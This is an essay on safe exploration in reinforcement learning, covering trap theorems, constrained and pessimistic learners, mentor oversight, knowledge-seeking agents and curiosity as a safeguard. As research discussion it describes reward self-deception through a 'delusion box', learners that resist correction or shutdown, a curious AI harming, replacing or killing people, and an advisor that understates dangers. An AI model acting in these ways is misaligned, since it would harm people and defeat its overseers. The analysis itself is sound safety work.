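Much reinforcement learning theory assumes that a learner can get from any situation to any other, and so can undo every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their learner cannot restart, and it may be in any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including one with traps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its future rewards.

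They call a learner strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

(best achievable value from here) − (value of the learner's policy from here) → 0

The words "from here" make this a fairly modest standard, because a learner stuck in a trap where no action brings any reward still meets it perfectly.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if a learner is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event, such as the learner's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. Cohen and colleagues call a learner "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because anything that can act freely in the real world has ways to destroy itself.

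The theorem requires one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption).

To see how the proof works, suppose a learner is in a room with a lever and earns 0.5 per step for safe work. Each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the learner. The learner pulls the lever 20 times, survives, and never touches it again.

A second room could be identical except that the 21st pull brings maximal reward forever. A short program can simulate this room, so the learner has to do well in it too. The two rooms behave identically until the 21st pull, so a learner that stops after 20 pulls in one room also stops in the other. In the second room it would earn 0.5 forever, even though one more pull would raise the value to 1, which breaks the definition. The learner therefore cannot stop after 20 pulls, or after any other number.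 The No Heaven Assumption matters because a learner that already had nearly maximal reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the lever.

The same argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the learner keeps completing the first four steps of a five-step plan, it is repeatedly one step away from an imagined reward of this kind, so it must eventually take the fifth step. It therefore repeatedly tries every plan that a program can describe, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

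The probability of surviving n pulls is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 pulls and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 pulls.

Curious learners are the clearest examples. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, a learner that is more likely to go on an expedition the more it expects to learn from it. The theorem applies to Inq because it is strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for learners that approach the best value only on average over time.

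### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not give a time by which the harm will occur. If the learner pulled the lever at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, it would have pulled it only seven times after a million steps and would still have a 93% chance of being intact.

Incapacitation may also be harmless. If engineers remove the lever and every other danger, the learner counts as incapacitated, although it may be working well. It also counts as incapacitated if the environment becomes safer quickly enough. For example, if the first pull carries a 1% risk and each later pull carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however often the learner pulls.

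Most importantly, the theorem does not rule out safe learners that accept less than optimal behaviour. Suppose pulling the lever once either raises the reward from 0.5 to 1 forever or ends all reward. A learner that maximises expected reward pulls only if it thinks the good outcome has a probability above 1/2. If it puts the probability at 10%, it never pulls the lever, even though it may be missing the higher reward. A strongly asymptotically optimal learner has to pull the lever eventually, however unlikely the good outcome seems.

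Cohen and colleagues give an example of a learner that explores at first and then sensibly stops. One button always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the learner thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that it will never pay and 1/4 that it pays from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once at the beginning, and going back to the first if it fails, has a value of at least

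0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the learner tries the button at step 100 and it fails, the probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the learner never tries again.

This kind of caution depends on the accuracy of the learner's beliefs. A learner that wrongly gives a deadly lever a 60% chance of being good will pull it at the first opportunity. In an online discussion of the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant asked what weaker guarantee could replace optimality without falling back on maximising expected reward. The only suggestion in reply was a guarantee that the learner will do at least as well as a mentor.

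### A limit on cost

Engineers usually add safety by giving the learner a second quantity to track, called the cost. A collision might have a cost of 1, for example, and safe driving a cost of 0. The learner then has to

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is a fixed budget. This differs from subtracting a penalty. If a crash subtracts 3 from the reward and the resulting surprise adds a curiosity bonus of 5, the learner has a reason to crash. No bonus can make up for exceeding the budget.

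However, the budget limits an average, so it can permit rare disasters. If a fatal crash counts as 100 against a budget of 1 per episode, a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes is acceptable. Over 100 episodes, it has a 63% chance of crashing at least once. Many algorithms for this problem also guarantee that the learner stays within the budget only after it has finished learning, so the guarantee doesn't cover exploration during learning.

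### Pessimism about the unknown

To keep to the budget from the first episode, the learner has to predict the cost of actions it has never tried. One approach is to consider every world model that fits the data so far and require the policy to be safe in all of them:

largest expected cost under any plausible model ≤ d

Suppose a learner has ten models of a car and a penalty limit of 1. Nine models predict no penalty on a new route, while the tenth predicts a collision with a penalty of 5. A learner that relied on the average, 0.5, would take the route, but a pessimistic learner would not.

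Disagreement among a learner's models about a route makes the route both dangerous and informative, and many curious learners would seek it out for the information. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) handles this by making the learner optimistic about how the environment works but pessimistic about the safety limits. The learner collects information where it is confident of staying within those limits. As its models improve, more routes become safe enough to explore.

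Finding the worst plausible model exactly is usually too hard. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw random models and require the policy to keep to a slightly reduced budget in each. This works if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. If a random model has a 1% chance of being close enough, the learner needs 299 samples to be 95% sure of having one. If the chance is one in a million, it needs about 3 million. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer samples are enough in practice, but the formal guarantee then doesn't apply.

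They tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The learner kept to the budget in every episode. When they applied the budget only to the average model, the learner exceeded it in both tasks.

Their learner also has no curiosity bonus. It maximises the task reward, but its route must pass through a minimum amount of epistemic uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the best route for the task is already informative enough. When no safe policy can meet it, the learner stops exploring. This form of boredom depends only on safe policies, so the learner may stop with much of its environment still unknown. It can also miss a better policy that it can reach only through unsafe ones.

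Every method of this kind needs prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues point out that no one can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the environment. Their learner must start with at least one policy that is safe under every model it initially considers possible.

### Exploring in simulation

A learner can also take its risks in a simulation. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the learner a cautious fallback policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data. The learner trains a second, more ambitious policy inside its world model, with a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. In the real world it checks every action this policy proposes and hands over to the fallback if

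cost so far + cautious estimate of the cost still to come ≥ d

leaving out the discount factor. The estimate assumes that the learner takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. It includes an extra charge for epistemic uncertainty, so the same uncertainty that attracts the learner in simulation restrains it in reality. Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has already used 6. A familiar action with an estimated further cost of 3 is acceptable. An unfamiliar one with the same predicted cost and a charge of 2 for uncertainty would bring the total to 11, so the fallback policy takes over.

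In the simulation, the episode ends when the fallback would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from then on. The ambitious policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever it can earn more by itself.

Wendl and colleagues tested this on a remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The learner controlled the car 60 times a second, with delays in the steering and the position measurements. The fallback policy came from a simple physics simulator. Over five runs, the learner ended up with about twice the fallback's reward and kept to the cost limit throughout training. The method also kept to the limit every time in five simulated tasks where the fallback had trained under slightly wrong physics.

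These are good results for learning on a real machine, but they don't involve the kind of danger in the theorem, because a toy car that hits a tyre can go back to the start. Both race-car studies rely on such restarts and limit the expected total cost without ruling out particular disasters. The learner also cannot use the simulation to foresee a danger that its world model and its estimate of uncertainty both miss.

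### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues respond to their theorem with a learner called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The higher this estimate, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it acts to maximize its expected reward.

Mentee, a learner that can ask a mentor for help, has two proven properties. The probability that it asks for help falls to zero, because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, measured in bits, and cannot keep gaining information forever. In the long run, its policy is at least as good as the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but it must avoid whatever the designer is worried about.

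One test of Mentee used a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help in 6.7% of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more reward than the mentor and more than three curious or randomly exploring learners, including Inq. All three kept exploring until they fell into traps.

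Mentee's exploration is safe, but it can still walk into a trap when it isn't exploring, because it wrongly expects a reward there. An alternative is to let the mentor veto the learner's actions, which interferes less with a learner that is doing well. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognise dangerous actions. However, a mentor might fail to recognise a complicated plan as dangerous when the learner proposes it, even if the mentor would never carry out that plan itself.

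Developers of language models use a related limit when they penalise a model for moving away from a trusted starting policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that this can fail for an advanced learner if the starting policy only predicts what a trusted person would do. One weakness of such penalties is that they don't depend on how permanent an action's consequences are. If the starting policy gives an action a probability of 1/1,024, always taking that action in that situation incurs a penalty of 10 bits, whether or not its effects can be undone. The paper suggests replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

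### A learner that wants only knowledge

All these methods restrain a learner that also works for an outside reward, but some theorists have studied learners whose only aim is knowledge. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define a learner that chooses actions to maximise the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in. They prove that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and that it doesn't treat noise as information.

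In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau told Muehlhauser that an earlier version of the agent, from 2011, sought high-entropy observations and so could get stuck watching a noisy TV. Simulations in *AIXIjs* (2017) confirmed the difference between the two versions on a grid with a noisy cell next to the start.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their learner avoids inescapable traps. This is consistent with the theorem about curious learners, because the learner avoids a trap in order to keep learning. If it can gain 3 bits of information in a trap and 100 elsewhere, it should stay out. Once it has gained those 100 bits, the trap is the only source of information left, and the learner has no reason under its objective to stay out. A learner also cannot avoid a trap that it has no reason to suspect.

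Knowledge-seeking learners are unusually resistant to self-deception. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares four learners, each with access to a hypothetical "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them.

| Aim | What the learner could make the box show | Does it keep using the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | The maximum reward at every step | Yes |
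| A goal defined by what it observes | The observations that count as success | Yes |
| Correct predictions | Any easily predictable sequence | Yes |
| Knowledge | Only what it already knows | No |

The reward-seeking learner starts using the box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box's existence, where r̄ is its average reward without the box. If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

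A learner that seeks knowledge gains nothing from feeding itself false observations, because it wrote the program that produces them. They rule out no possibilities about the outside world, and they replace real observations that might have done so. Orseau told Muehlhauser that rewards are easy to fake, but a learner cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would introduce.

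The argument is informal, and it assumes a learner with unlimited computing power and a perfect memory. A real learner could have the box show a series from a pseudo-random number generator, forget the seed, and later rediscover it. The learner would then have made genuine progress on a puzzle it had set itself, but would have learned nothing about the world.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking learner may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four they compare that behaves as its designers intended. That makes it predictable in one respect, but not necessarily safe. They also expect it to stop its environment from modifying its program, since a damaged learner would learn less. That environment includes the people who might want to correct it or switch it off, so it could resist them too.

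### Would curiosity protect people?

Elon Musk made the best-known case for curiosity as a safeguard in 2023, when he was setting up the AI company xAI. In a television interview that April, he said that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are an interesting part of it. At the company's launch in July, he argued that a maximally curious AI would side with humanity, since humanity is much more interesting than its absence.

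Schmidhuber has made a similar argument in interviews. He expects curious machines to be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, at least while they don't fully understand them. He also expects them to be interested mostly in one another and to move into space, where most of the resources are, so they would have few reasons for conflict with people.

The argument has some force because people are complicated and keep producing new ideas. If they disappeared, a machine would permanently lose much of what it could have learned from them. A machine that can't yet predict what it will study later has a reason not to destroy anything unique.

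A machine with great power over its surroundings might replace people even if it found them interesting, because it could make something more interesting from the same matter and energy. Suppose a lifeless planet offers 1 unit of information, a planet full of people 100, and the same planet covered in laboratories and artificial ecosystems 1,000. The machine would choose the laboratories and ecosystems, even though people are far more interesting to it than a lifeless planet. What interests or bores the machine may also differ from what interests or bores people. A machine rewarded for surprise can prefer static, and one rewarded for learning progress can prefer a telephone directory.

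The machine's interest in people may also run out, as Schmidhuber's qualification suggests. If each new person taught it 1% less than the person before, all eight billion would teach it no more than 100 times what the first person did. After studying 1,000 people, it would have only 0.004% of that total left to learn. People might stay interesting for longer if their culture kept changing in ways the machine could not foresee. Even then, it might need only a small population, or a detailed record of one.

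A curious machine may run harmful experiments even on people it finds interesting. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to a city descending into chaos if the power failed for a month. It may learn almost nothing about this by watching the city on ordinary days, but it would gain 1 bit of information by cutting the power. The definition of information gain includes no penalty for the harm. A learner that aims to predict the results of every possible action has a reason to be curious about cruel ones too.

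Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes this more precise because it applies to any event. If killing its operators remains accessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal learner, and the No Heaven Assumption holds, the learner will eventually kill them with probability 1. Real machines won't meet this standard of optimality exactly, so the theorem doesn't predict what they will do. But it shows that very thorough exploration is dangerous to people unless something else removes the opportunity to harm them.

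A designer could combine curiosity with a strict limit on harm to people. The protection would then come from the limit rather than the curiosity, and the designer would face the difficulties described above: defining harm, predicting it for actions nobody has tried, and finding a safe policy to start from.

### Explaining without experimenting

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to separate understanding from action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Cohen and others, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations but has no goals of its own in the world. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and a second uses them to answer questions with probabilities. If several theories fit equally well, the answers should reflect all of them.

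Such a system would still have a world model and reduce its uncertainty, but it would have no policy trained to collect informative observations. In the example of the city, it would report a 50% chance of chaos. It would have no reason to cut the power, because it isn't rewarded for becoming more certain.

The data already available can't answer some questions, so people would have to run the missing experiments. The system could help by estimating how informative each experiment would be and what harm it might do, as long as its training didn't reward it for the information that followed. Such a reward would give the system a reason to recommend informative experiments and understate their dangers, and it would then be exploring through the people who followed its advice.

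Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for machines that do act. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm, and the machine could act only if that probability was below a threshold. This resembles the pessimistic checks on the race car, but uses a much broader definition of harm. The guardrail would need good estimates for actions unlike any in the data. A developer could also turn the system back into an agent fairly easily, by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer.
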